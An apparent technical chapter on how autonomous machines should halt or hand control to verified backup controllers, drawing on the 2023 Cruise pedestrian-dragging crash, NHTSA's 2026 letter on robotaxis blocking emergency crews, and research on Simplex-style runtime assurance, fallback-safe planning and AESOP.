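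Under UN Regulation 157, which governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems for motorways, the system first asks the driver to take over. If the driver hasn't responded after at least ten seconds, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 meters per second squared. The original version covered speeds up to 60 km/h and kept the car in its lane throughout. Braking at 4 meters per second squared, a car doing 60 km/h stops in about four seconds and 35 meters, typically in a traffic jam where everyone else is slow too. Amendments that took effect in 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes. From 130 km/h, the same braking takes about nine seconds and 160 meters, and the car may end up stationary in a lane where others are driving at full speed.

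An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) addresses whether a stop in a live lane counts as a minimal risk condition by dividing the term in two. The "attainable" condition is the best that the automated system can reach with what still works. The "expected" condition is the best that a fully working system could reach, given the road and the rest of the vehicle. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both may be a stop in the lane. But if a collision with a deer destroys the sensors and the system can't tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, the attainable condition is a stop in the lane and the expected one is a stop on the shoulder. Under this proposal, the automated system has failed in the deer case, even if it did the best it could.

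Without this distinction, the minimal risk condition would be whatever state a system manages to reach. Every car that can brake would then reach it, and nothing would distinguish level 4 from level 3. The essay concedes that drawing a line between the automated system and the rest of the vehicle can be difficult.

The distinction is useful for judging a design, but the car on the road can only do what is possible. After the deer strike it should stop in its lane, and its designers should be held responsible for the missing backup sensors. Heading for the shoulder without being able to detect what was in the way would be riskier.

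Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, chose how a car would stop based on what the car could still do. It published this scheme as part of an engineering analysis by the consulting firm Exponent (Cruise, 2024).

| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault | Works until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under tighter limits if needed, and returns for repair |
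| 3 | Fault that puts its driving at risk | Pulls over to the side of the road and parks |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on a secondary system while steering clear of places such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The scheme sensibly has the car attempt less as it becomes less capable, but it grades only faults in the car's own equipment. A car whose equipment all works can still be badly wrong about its surroundings.

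### The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023

At about 9:29 that evening, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The collision threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her, and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her roughly 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, before its final stop.

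Exponent's analysis for Cruise traces the second movement to two errors. After a collision, the software chose between an emergency stop and milder responses, depending partly on which side of the car had been hit. It inferred the side from where its sensors had last tracked nearby objects. Just before the impact, the relevant lidar sensors had only the woman's raised leg in view, bent out toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and registered a side impact. The prescribed response was to stop in the outermost lane, whereas an emergency stop would have kept the car in place.

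The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge. The software therefore rejected the position as a stopping place and drove on to find another.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The software had intermittently failed to classify the woman as a pedestrian, but this did not affect its response, because after a collision it treated every object other than a motor vehicle as a pedestrian. Better recognition of pedestrians would have changed the response only if it had also corrected the software's estimate of her position.

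A much cruder check eventually stopped the car. Her body was resisting its motion, and the left rear wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the other wheels. At 5.8 seconds the accumulated mismatch put the car into a degraded state, and it stopped three seconds later. Without this check, Koopman notes, the car might have dragged her as far as 100 feet. One of its side cameras had her lower legs in view the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them.

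So a fallback can do more harm than staying still if the system has misjudged the situation. The pull-over was meant to reduce risk, and would have if the software had been right about where the woman was. To move safely, the car needed correct information about her position, the lane and the path ahead, none of which it needed to stay where it was. A system's information is also especially open to doubt right after a collision, since the system did not predict the collision in time to avoid it.

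Remote staff could have supplied some of what was missing. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over, and one of them later described seeing the woman thrown onto the hood and hearing the bumps. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their approval before it moved. The earlier arithmetic supports this. With its made-up figures, waiting an extra minute in the lane instead of on the shoulder adds a crash risk of about 1 in 11,000. If dragging someone is as bad as the crash, moving immediately is better only if there is less than a 1 in 11,000 chance that a person is under the car and a remote worker would realize it. It would be extraordinary to assume the chance is that low just after the car has hit an object that its software treats as a pedestrian.

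Koopman suggests that engineers may have designed the car to move so quickly because earlier incidents, in which stranded robotaxis blocked traffic, had drawn intense criticism. If so, trying to reduce the harm from standing still made the more dangerous response more likely.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered the software in 950 vehicles. The company estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of the same defect once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles in total, so ordinary driving was unlikely to have exposed the problem earlier. The company said the car would have stayed put with the updated software.

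Cruise commissioned the investigation and supplied much of its data, and the published version has many redactions. Koopman advises readers to assume that it presents the most favorable picture possible. The findings about the second movement are still damaging to the company. Exponent stated that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

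Koopman proposes that before a car moves at all after a collision, the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be underneath it, should be unambiguous. The crash does not justify a broader rule that a car must never move after a collision, because staying in place could be fatal if the car has stopped on a railroad crossing.

### Stopped cars and emergency services

A driverless car that stays still protects anyone who may be under it, but it can harm people elsewhere. On July 8, 2026, the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. According to the letter, the agency had documented multiple cases in which cars drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to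 respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026).

A car that drives into an emergency scene should have stopped sooner, while one that blocks an ambulance may have stopped in the wrong place or stayed there too long. The letter doesn't separate or count these failures, so it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from halting. Fire and police leaders were more specific, telling regulators that the performance of driverless fleets, Waymo's in particular, was "backsliding" and that cars often froze on active roads (Leong, 2026, *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*).

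Rare conflicts add up across a fleet. Suppose a halted car blocks a narrow street for 30 minutes, and a fire engine needs that street once every ten days. The chance that the two coincide is about 0.2%. If a city's fleet has 50 such halts a day, one of them will block a fire engine about every ten days.

Even this is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that cars halt at random. Smoke, flares and people directing traffic by hand are likely to trigger halts because they are unusual in training data, and they occur where emergency crews are working. Halts will therefore tend to cluster where they do the most harm. They can also cluster because many cars run the same software, as when Waymo cars stopped on the streets during San Francisco's December 2025 power outage.

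NHTSA wrote that such scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" It called the inability to detect and respond to them a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for when a system works as built but its design is inadequate for the conditions it meets.

The letter called on companies to fix the problem immediately, announced that the agency would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions, and warned of enforcement against those that failed to address significant safety concerns. It did not create a new rule, but NHTSA's press release, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, added that the agency had begun work on national performance standards for automated vehicles and on its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017.

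The month before, after robotaxis blocked first responders, Texas had already announced that it would require licenses and emergency response plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). Waymo's June recall over freeway construction zones included software that improves how its cars respond to emergency vehicles in what may be such a zone (Waymo, 2026). That fix is useful in one setting, but NHTSA's complaint was about emergency scenes in general.

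Halting therefore has to leave some functions running. A stopped car still needs to warn other drivers, let people at the scene reach someone in charge, and move when they ask. After the Cruise crash, emergency crews used the car's communication link to ask remote staff to keep it in place while they freed the woman. A car that had shut down completely could not have handled a request to move or to stay in place.

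### When halting is safe

The cases so far suggest four conditions:

- A passive state exists, in which the system can remain without doing anything.
- Other people and machines can get around it.
- Nobody depends on its service continuing, at least for as long as the halt is likely to last.
- It has not left an operation half finished.

A driverless car stopped on a wide shoulder usually meets all four conditions. One stopped in a narrow street fails the second when an ambulance arrives, and one with a person trapped underneath may fail the first. Systems that don't move through traffic can fail the conditions in other ways.

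| System | Passive state | Way around it | Dependence on the service | Half-finished operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot after the first cut | Arms can hold still, briefly | Surgeon can take over | Patient, possibly within minutes | Yes |
| Power grid controller | Settings can stay fixed for a while | Operators can give instructions | Everyone connected to the grid | Sometimes |
| Database migration | Only if the database can undo the work | Depends on what it has locked | Users of the database | Yes, unless it works in complete steps |

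A surgical robot that refuses to start does the patient little harm if the operation can wait. Once the surgeon has cut into the patient, stopping the arms may prevent a wrong movement, but the patient keeps breathing and bleeding. Even the instruction to stop is ambiguous, because an instrument clamping an artery must keep its grip, while one pulling on tissue may tear it by holding on. The designer has to decide what each instrument should do when the robot halts, and the surgical team has to be ready to finish by hand, since halting can only give others time to act.

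A power grid controller can stop issuing instructions without stopping the grid, because power stations continue to run on their last settings. But supply has to match demand from moment to moment, and demand keeps changing. If demand is rising by 2,000 megawatts an hour and the stations have 500 megawatts of automatic reserve, the reserve will run out after 15 minutes. A controller that adjusts schedules every few minutes can therefore halt safely if operators can take over before the reserve runs out, but one that balances the grid second by second can't.

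Stopping part of the power grid is riskier still. Protective devices disconnect an overloaded line to prevent damage, which is fail-safe behavior for that line. Its load then moves to other lines, which may overload and disconnect in turn. On August 14, 2003, such a cascade cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The system as a whole can become dangerous even when each component goes to its own safe state.

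A database migration, which moves records from an old structure to a new one, poses no physical danger, but it clearly shows the problem with stopping halfway. Suppose a program has converted 600,000 of a million customer records when its monitor raises an alarm. If the program halts there, software written for the old format will fail on the converted records, and software written for the new one will fail on the rest. If the program has also locked the table, nobody can use any of the records until someone releases the lock.

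Many databases can prevent this by grouping changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the program stops midway, the database restores the original records, so halting at once is safe. But some databases make changes to a table's structure permanent immediately, even during a transaction, and a transaction can't recall an email or payment the program has already sent.

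For large migrations, engineers often create safe stopping places. They add the new structure beside the old one, have the software write to both, and copy the existing records in small batches. After checking the copy, they switch readers to the new structure and delete the old one last. The program can halt between any two of these steps and leave a working database, but the deletion makes the migration hard to reverse. Stopping just after an irreversible step is too late to prevent the harm it does, so the program should check its monitor before the deletion, when stopping only means using some extra disk space and keeping two copies in agreement.

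## Switching to a simpler, trusted controller

If a system can't safely stop where it is, a backup controller can take over from the learned one. The backup can either continue the task more cautiously or bring the system to a place where it can stop, as when a driverless car moves to a minimal risk condition. The switch has to happen while the system is still in a situation the backup can rescue it from.

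### The Simplex architecture

Most designs of this kind build on the Simplex architecture, which Sha (2001) described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It has three parts:

- A high-performance controller does the task well but has no safety guarantee. Today it is often a neural network.
- A backup controller, simple enough for engineers to verify, keeps the system safe, though it may be slow or clumsy.
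- A decision module tracks the state of the system and selects which controller's commands reach the motors.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the idea with a program that sorts lists. Suppose programmers have a fast sorting program they can't verify and a slow one they have proved correct. They can run the fast one, prevent it from altering the items, and check in a single pass whether its output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, they use the slow program instead. The list is always sorted correctly, and usually quickly.

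A command to a machine is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. The decision module therefore checks only whether the backup could still handle the machine's state after the command is carried out. If so, the module lets the command through, even if it is a poor one.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real-world example. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which engineers understood well after more than 25 years of use. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions where the secondary one can stabilize it.

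*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasizes that the backup doesn't have to do the same job as the main controller. A delivery robot's backup never has to deliver anything, which makes it much easier to verify. But the backup must still work when the main controller fails. Sha requires, among other things, that faults in the complex software not corrupt the backup and that the backup always run on time. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) addresses the timing with a set of backups that run at different rates, so a computer with limited capacity can switch among them.

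### The last safe moment to switch

The backup's recoverable region is the set of states from which it can bring the system to safety. At each check, the decision module computes every state the system could reach before the next check, whatever the learned controller does. If all of these states lie in the recoverable region, the learned controller keeps control until the next check. Otherwise the backup takes over at once.

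Suppose a car is driving at $v = 20$ meters per second (72 km/h) toward a stationary obstacle at distance $D$. The backup controller brakes at $b = 5$ meters per second squared, so from this speed the car needs $v^2/2b = 40$ meters to stop. The decision module runs every $T = 0.5$ seconds. Between checks, the worst thing the learned controller can do is accelerate at $a = 2$ meters per second squared.

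In that worst case, the car covers 10.25 meters before the next check and reaches 21 meters per second, from which the backup needs 44.1 meters to stop. The learned controller may therefore keep control only if

$$D \ge vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b} = 10.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 \text{ meters}.$$

The car passes the check 60 meters from the obstacle. If it holds its speed, it is 50 meters away at the next check, where the backup takes over and stops it 10 meters short. If it accelerates instead, it still stops 5.65 meters short.

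Waiting to switch until the backup can barely stop from the car's present position can be too late. At 42 meters the backup can still stop, so the learned controller would keep control for another half second. The car would then be 32 meters away, and even with full braking it would hit the obstacle at 8.9 meters per second.

Waiting until a collision is imminent is worse. At 15 meters, the car can't reach the obstacle before the next check, so a module that looked only for collisions before then would let it continue. The backup would take over at 5 meters, and the car would crash at 18.7 meters per second. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that physical systems have inertia, so by the time the next state is unsafe, it may be too late to correct course.

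| Distance when braking starts | Outcome from 20 meters per second |
|---|---|
| 54 meters | Stops 14 meters short |
| 40 meters | Stops just at the obstacle |
| 30 meters | Hits it at 10 meters per second |
| 20 meters | Hits it at 14 meters per second |
| 10 meters | Hits it at 17 meters per second |

At 40 meters the obstacle is still two seconds away, and a passenger might not be worried yet. A vehicle that starts braking 10 meters later will hit the obstacle at half its original speed.

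The formula also shows that infrequent checks and a weak backup limit the learned controller. If the module checked every 0.1 seconds, the required distance would fall to 42.8 meters, and the learned controller could keep control for another 11.5 meters. If the backup braked only half as hard, the distance would rise to 98 meters, and the learned controller would have to give up control earlier even when it was working properly.

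### Checking a stored plan

The braking example is easy because one formula describes the whole recoverable region. For most machines, finding that region and proving that the backup works throughout it is difficult. Mehmood and colleagues avoid the problem by checking individual plans while the system runs. In their Black-Box Simplex, each step goes as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes its next command.
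2. A backup planner adds further commands that should bring the system to safety.
3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence using a model of the system.
4. If the system would stay safe throughout and indefinitely afterwards, the module stores the sequence and carries out its first command. If not, or if the simulation takes too long, it carries out the next command from the sequence it already has.

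Suppose the car at 60 meters proposes to accelerate for half a second, and the planner adds braking to a standstill. The sequence needs 54.35 meters, so the module accepts it. At the next check, the car is 49.75 meters away at 21 meters per second and proposes to accelerate again. Accelerating and then braking would need 59.15 meters, so the module rejects the proposal and carries out the rest of the stored sequence, which is to brake, and the car stops 5.65 meters short.

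The backup planner can now be wrong or crash without making the system unsafe. Mehmood and colleagues proved that if the system starts with a safe sequence and the module accepts only safe ones, the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do. A module could meet that condition by rejecting every sequence, so they also proved that the learned controller always stays in control if its commands are recoverable and the planner and module are good enough.

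The last command in a stored sequence must be safe to repeat forever, so an aircraft in flight can't end with a command to stop. For a simulation of F-16s flying toward each other across a circle, the researchers therefore began with a plan in which each aircraft flies in its own circle forever. Their backup planner used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system that had mostly been analyzed with only two aircraft. The table compares these networks on their own with the networks inside Black-Box Simplex, which had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

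| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

The smaller gap with four aircraft is an improvement because the aircraft stayed closer to their intended routes and still met the limit. In another simulation, 12 robots crossed a circle, and the module fell back on stored commands ten times. All the robots reached their targets without colliding.

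The method relies on the simulation instead of a proof that the backup is safe, so the module must finish the simulation in time and the model must be accurate.

### Keeping an escape plan that doesn't need vision

In both designs, the decision module has to know the system's state. A car whose vision has failed may not know $D$, and then it can't tell whether it can still stop. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) deals with this case by always keeping an escape plan that the system can carry out without learned vision.

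Their method rests on a recovery set, a set of states in which the system can remain safely once it has got there. Let $f$ give the next state, $g(x)$ the measurements that are still reliable in state $x$, $\pi_R$ a recovery policy that uses only those measurements, and $w$ any disturbance in an expected range $W$, such as wind. The set $X_R$ is a recovery set if

$$f(x, \pi_R(g(x)), w) \in X_R \quad \text{for all } x \in X_R,\ w \in W.$$

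A drone that has landed in a field is in such a state. With its motors off, it stays there without seeing anything.

The controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which means it plans several moves ahead, carries out the first and then plans again. At every step, it computes a normal plan that uses vision and an escape plan that doesn't. The escape plan must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps and stay safe on the way, despite any expected disturbance and any vision error within a chosen tolerance.

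Both plans must begin with the same command. If the monitor raises an alarm after the drone has carried out that command, the drone has already taken the first step of its escape plan and can continue with the second. It doesn't need to plan an escape using images it can no longer trust.

This changes how the system behaves even when nothing has gone wrong. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a strip where it must not land, such as a busy road. It slowed near the road while it could still land on the near side, and crossed only once it had a feasible plan to land on the far side. A drone that looked for an escape only after its vision failed came down on the road.

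### The aircraft taxiing experiment

Sinha and colleagues (2023) tested the whole method on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. A neural network estimated from camera images how far the aircraft was from the center line and which way it was pointing. They had trained the network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings. In a demonstration without a fallback, rain began 20 seconds into each of 20 runs, and the aircraft left the runway every time.

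The fallback was to brake to a stop, which required only the aircraft's speed, measured by internal sensors. The aircraft had to stay within 6 meters of the center line. The researchers counted the vision system as unreliable if its estimate was off by more than 1.3 meters or 7 degrees. Their monitor used a second network, trained to reproduce images from clear mornings, and treated a poor reproduction as a sign of trouble.

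The researchers used 100 runs in varied weather to set the monitor's threshold and 900 more to test it. With the allowed risk set at 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of those that stopped would have left it if they had continued. The monitor almost never stopped an aircraft whose vision remained reliable, even with the allowed risk set at 5%.

They set the threshold with conformal prediction, a method that uses past cases to limit how often a prediction will be wrong. If vision failed in $n$ of the calibration runs, the chance that the monitor misses a new failure is at most

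$$\delta + \frac{1}{n+1},$$

where $\delta$ is a tolerance chosen by the designer. To guarantee a total risk of 5%, the designer needs at least 19 runs in which vision failed. A risk of 1% requires 99 and a risk of 0.1% requires 999. With fewer, the monitor can meet the guarantee only by raising an alarm every time. That is far less data than it takes to retrain a vision network, but it is a lot of failures to collect on a real runway.

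The guarantee also depends on new failures resembling those in the calibration runs. Rain was unfamiliar to the vision network, but the researchers had included it when they calibrated the monitor. Volcanic ash would have been new to both, so the calibration gives no assurance that the monitor would detect it.

### Learned controllers inside Simplex

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) used a learned controller to drive a simulated delivery robot that had to stay within 1 meter of a planned path. Their backup controller drove at no more than 0.5 meters per second and used pure pursuit, a standard method that steers toward a point a little farther along the path.

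To find the recoverable region, they ran the backup from each of 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths. From the starting states they accepted, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 meters from the path. Since it could move at most 0.05 meters between checks, they tightened this limit to 0.631 meters for the switching boundary. This margin serves the same purpose as the extra distance in the braking example.

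The experiment compared two versions of the learned controller, one fully trained and one whose training was deliberately cut short. The table shows results over 30 runs for each controller on a track with sharp corners.

| Controller | Largest distance from path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained, alone | 1.375 meters | 0.730 meters per second |
| Fully trained, inside Simplex | 0.708 meters | 0.492 meters per second |
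| Training cut short, alone | 2.753 meters | 0.805 meters per second |
| Training cut short, inside Simplex | 0.936 meters | 0.500 meters per second |
| Backup alone | 0.539 meters | 0.490 meters per second |

Simplex kept both learned controllers within the limit, but the robot was hardly any faster than with the backup alone. The learned controller helped more on a gently curving track, where the robot averaged 0.543 meters per second with the fully trained version inside Simplex and 0.498 with the backup alone. On the track with corners, however, a more refined hand-designed controller averaged 0.949 meters per second and never strayed more than 0.734 meters. For this task, a better conventional controller would have helped the robot more than the learned one did.

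*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment on real hardware in which a small neural network balanced a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. The decision module combined the angles and speeds into an instability index, scaled so that the backup should be able to recover from any state with an index below 1. When someone gave the pendulum a strong push, the network drove it toward instability. The backup took over and steadied it, and the network then resumed control.

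The researchers ran the network and the backup in separate virtual machines on one chip, so that a crash in the network's software, or an attack on it, would not stop the backup. The module also checked that the network's commands arrived on time. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest command took 3.98 milliseconds, just under the 4-millisecond limit.

### When the main and backup systems fail together

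Simplex assumes that whatever disables the learned controller leaves the backup and the decision module working. Suppose the car in the braking example measures distance with a single camera system, which reports 80 meters when the obstacle is 45 meters away, so the decision module lets the learned controller continue. Half a second later the car is 35 meters from the obstacle and can't stop in time, even if engineers have carefully verified the brakes.

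The usual remedy is to give the backup a different source of information. In a second experiment, Nesti and colleagues drove a rover down a corridor with a backup that used only lidar, because they judged cameras more prone to errors from lighting and less accurate at estimating distance. The backup lowered the speed limit in stages as the rover approached an obstacle, then stopped it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box into the rover's path, the backup sent a stop command within 100 milliseconds.

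The neural network and the backup were only partly separate, because both steered by the same three lidar distances. The camera served only to recognize a code at the end of the corridor. The design protected the rover from a bad network, but a lidar fault could have made both controllers steer wrongly.

Another remedy is a fallback that needs less information, as in the taxiing experiment, where the aircraft could stop without knowing its position on the runway. However, Sinha and colleagues (2023) assume that the remaining measurements are always accurate, so the fallback still depends on some sensors.

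Under strict separation, the backup may have to ignore useful information from the learned system. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) examines when a backup can safely use that information. It builds on an earlier design in which a simple lidar-based detector stops the car if the neural network has missed an obstacle. This detector has no lane information, so it may stop the car for an object in the next lane. In the new design, the detector can use the network's estimate of the lane boundaries.

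They permit this because the network's lane estimate and obstacle detection don't depend on each other. If only obstacle detection fails, the backup still has correct lanes and stops the car when necessary. They prohibit the backup from using any earlier processing step that the network's obstacle detection depends on, because a fault there could make both systems miss the same obstacle.

This test is weaker than it looks when inputs are out of distribution. Lane and obstacle estimates can be independent in that sense even if they come from the same images, and in the experiments one network produced both. An unfamiliar scene could make both estimates wrong at once, a case that Bansal and colleagues exclude from their guarantee.

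Suppose a lane error by itself leads to unsafe behavior 20% of the time, a missed obstacle does so 80% of the time if nothing catches it, and a lane error misleads the backup half the time. If both errors occur, the formulas from Bansal and colleagues give a chance of unsafe behavior of 20% with the fully separate backup, 52% with the cooperative one and 84% with no backup. They call the added risk marginal, but that depends on how often the two errors occur together, which they didn't measure.

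### When the model of the system is wrong

The decision module also needs an accurate model of how the machine responds to commands. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 meters per second squared, but the module still calculates with 5. At 54.35 meters from the obstacle, the module lets the learned controller continue, and the car accelerates. The backup takes over at the next check, as designed, but the car hits the obstacle at 9.4 meters per second.

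Designers can plan for the worst conditions they expect. If the module assumed the wet-road figure, it would require 65.4 meters and avoid the crash, but it would also switch 11 meters too early on every dry road. Black-Box Simplex can similarly check a range of possible states instead of a single predicted path. For seven robots with uncertain positions or small disturbances, the check took about 2 milliseconds or less. The designer still has to choose the range, and the proof doesn't cover anything outside it.

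Simulating the backup from many starting states can also miss bad cases. On the track with sharp corners, the robot with the undertrained controller strayed 0.936 meters, although the simulations had predicted at most 0.681. Jäger and colleagues (2025) attribute this to corners their analysis hadn't covered. The robot stayed within its 1-meter limit because the designers had left room for error, so the result is better evidence for generous margins than for the accuracy of the analysis.

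Nesti and colleagues also relied on a margin. Their pendulum's decision module checked only the present state, not where the next command might lead, because time was short and they believed their estimate of the recoverable region was much smaller than the real one. When they varied their model's parameters by 5%, they found no state on the estimated boundary from which the backup failed. They note that such sampling can't provide an absolute guarantee, and that a design should normally include the look-ahead.

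Testing on the actual machine can show how much margin it needs. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) found that predicting one step ahead was enough in a simulation that matched their equations exactly. They then used a more realistic simulation to find how far ahead the module had to predict, and tests on a physical robot gave a similar result.

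### Switching back and forth

Returning control to the learned controller as soon as the car passes the check can cause repeated switching. The car that began braking at 50 meters passes the check again after a second and a half, when it is 25.6 meters from the obstacle and has slowed to 12.5 meters per second. If the learned controller then takes over and accelerates, the car fails the next check half a second later and the backup brakes again. The car remains safe but lurches. In other machines, rapid switching wears out motors, and alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller alone would keep it stable.

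One solution is to make the backup keep control for a minimum time. Jäger and colleagues (2025) used 12.45 seconds, the longest the backup took to recover in their simulations. At half a meter per second, the robot covers about 6 meters in that time, and the straight stretches between corners were only 7.5 to 10 meters long. A switch at one corner could therefore leave the backup in control most of the way to the next, which probably explains much of the lost speed.

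Separate thresholds for leaving and returning are more flexible. The backup took over the pendulum when the instability index reached 1 and gave up control only when the index had fallen to 0.1. A small disturbance near either threshold can't cause repeated switching, and the backup keeps control only as long as necessary. Jäger and colleagues (2026) replaced their fixed waiting time with this kind of rule.

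A designer can also blend the two controllers' commands and shift the weight gradually toward the backup as danger increases. This gives smoother motion, but Jäger and colleagues (2026) note that blending is hard to prove safe and that conflicting commands can cancel out. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the averaged command may steer straight into it.

Some systems don't return control automatically. In the rover experiment, a person had to acknowledge a safety stop before the network could drive again. The fallback-safe method cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, which suits an aircraft that has stopped on a runway better than a drone that has to finish a long trip.

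Designers can also reduce the number of needless switches. Jäger and colleagues (2026) calculated separate recoverable regions for different degrees of bend in the path, so a robot on a straight sidewalk needs to be able to recover only on the path ahead, not on the sharpest bend it might meet. They also gave the robot several backups with different settings. The learned controller can keep control if any one of them could recover, which gives it more freedom than a single backup would. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

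Lane information served the same purpose in the cooperative design of Bansal and colleagues. They simulated a car whose neural network had missed a stationary obstacle, with ten runs for each design. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car with only the network crashed every time, while the cars with either backup always stopped. When the obstacle was in the next lane and posed no danger, the older backup kept stopping the car, which finished its route in only one run. The car with the cooperative backup finished in seven runs.

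Before taking over, the backup can also alert the learned system to what it has missed and let it make a new plan. Bansal and colleagues tried this in a separate simulation, with a planner that could accept such corrections. The car completed the route in 29 of 39 runs, changing lanes early enough to pass an obstacle in its path. A correction helps only if it arrives while the car still has room to act on it, and the backup must keep enough distance to stop the car if the new plan is no better.

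## Choosing a fallback in an unfamiliar situation

In Simplex designs, engineers choose in advance what the backup controller does, and that may be the wrong thing to do in a situation nobody foresaw. A drone whose only fallback is to land in a particular field will land there even if the field is on fire. It could work out a better fallback when the alarm comes, but that takes time. If a language model takes three seconds to answer, a car moving at 20 meters per second travels 60 meters in the meantime and may pass the exit it should have taken.

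Two systems deal with this delay differently. AESOP, by Sinha and colleagues (2024), keeps several fallbacks available until a language model has chosen one. FORTRESS, by Ganai and colleagues, does most of the slow computation before any alarm goes off.

### Keeping options open

AESOP works as follows:

1. The fast embedding check described earlier raises an alarm at an unusual observation.
2. The alarm starts a slower language model, which receives a description of the drone's task and a list of the objects in view. Its answer is either that the drone can carry on or that it should go to one of several recovery sets, such as a field or a parking lot.
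3. Until the answer arrives, a planner flies the drone so that every recovery set on the list stays within reach.

At every step, the planner computes one plan for the normal trip and one escape plan for each recovery set. Let $u^i_k$ be the command that plan $i$ gives $k$ steps from now, with plan 0 the normal one, and let $x^i_{T+1}$ be the state in which plan $i$ ends. For all escape plans $i$ and $j$, the planner requires

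$$u^i_0 = u^0_0, \qquad u^i_k = u^j_k \ \text{ for } k < K, \qquad x^i_{T+1} \in X_R^i.$$

All plans share their first command, as in the fallback-safe controller from the taxiing experiment. The escape plans also share their first $K$ commands, where $K$ is the maximum number of steps the language model may take to answer, and each ends in its own recovery set $X_R^i$. After an alarm, the drone follows these shared commands, so every escape plan is still available when the answer arrives.

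The drone usually has to slow down to do this. Suppose it is flying at 5 meters per second, can brake at 2.5 meters per second squared, and is 10 meters from the far edge of a field. It needs 5 meters to stop. If it holds its speed for the 1.5 seconds the model needs, it covers 7.5 meters and can no longer stop over the field. If it slows to 4 meters per second in that time, it covers 6.75 meters and can stop in another 3.2 meters, just inside the edge. The planner slows the drone to satisfy the constraints, without a separate rule for slowing down at an alarm. If the model took longer, the drone would have to brake harder.

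Sinha and colleagues tested this in 500 simulated flights, each with a dangerous anomaly. The drone reached the language model's chosen recovery set every time. It succeeded in only 23% of flights with the older fallback-safe controller, and in 15% with a planner that looked for an escape only after the model had answered. The fallback-safe controller always had some escape plan ready, but it did not allow for the model's response time. In one flight, the drone could reach two grassy fields when the alarm came, but it flew on while the model was running and could no longer reach either field by the time the model chose them.

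Both rival methods continued the normal trip until the answer arrived. The comparison leaves out the simpler option of braking and hovering at every alarm. A drone with enough battery might preserve most of the same choices by hovering. AESOP's advantage should be greater for machines that can't wait in place, or that would lose too much time by stopping at every false alarm.

The researchers also flew a real drone that had to land on a red box. The drone diverted to a blue box when another drone was already on the red one, and hovered in a holding zone when both boxes were occupied. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the fast check, but the language model classified it as harmless and the drone landed as planned.

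### What the guarantee covers

Sinha and colleagues proved that if the planner can find a valid set of plans at the start, the drone will always stay within its physical limits and have at least one recovery set within reach. If the language model chooses a recovery set, the drone will be inside it within $T+1$ steps of the alarm.

The proof starts from a valid escape plan. Removing the command the drone has just carried out, and adding one at the end that keeps it in the recovery set, gives a valid plan for the next step. Such a command always exists, by the definition of the recovery set. After an alarm, the planner shortens its horizon by one step at a time, so the rest of the old plan is always valid.

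The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The language model always answers within $K$ steps.
- The drone moves exactly as its equations predict. Unlike the fallback-safe controller, AESOP makes no allowance for disturbances such as wind.
- At least one recovery set is within reach at the start, and the recovery sets really are safe.

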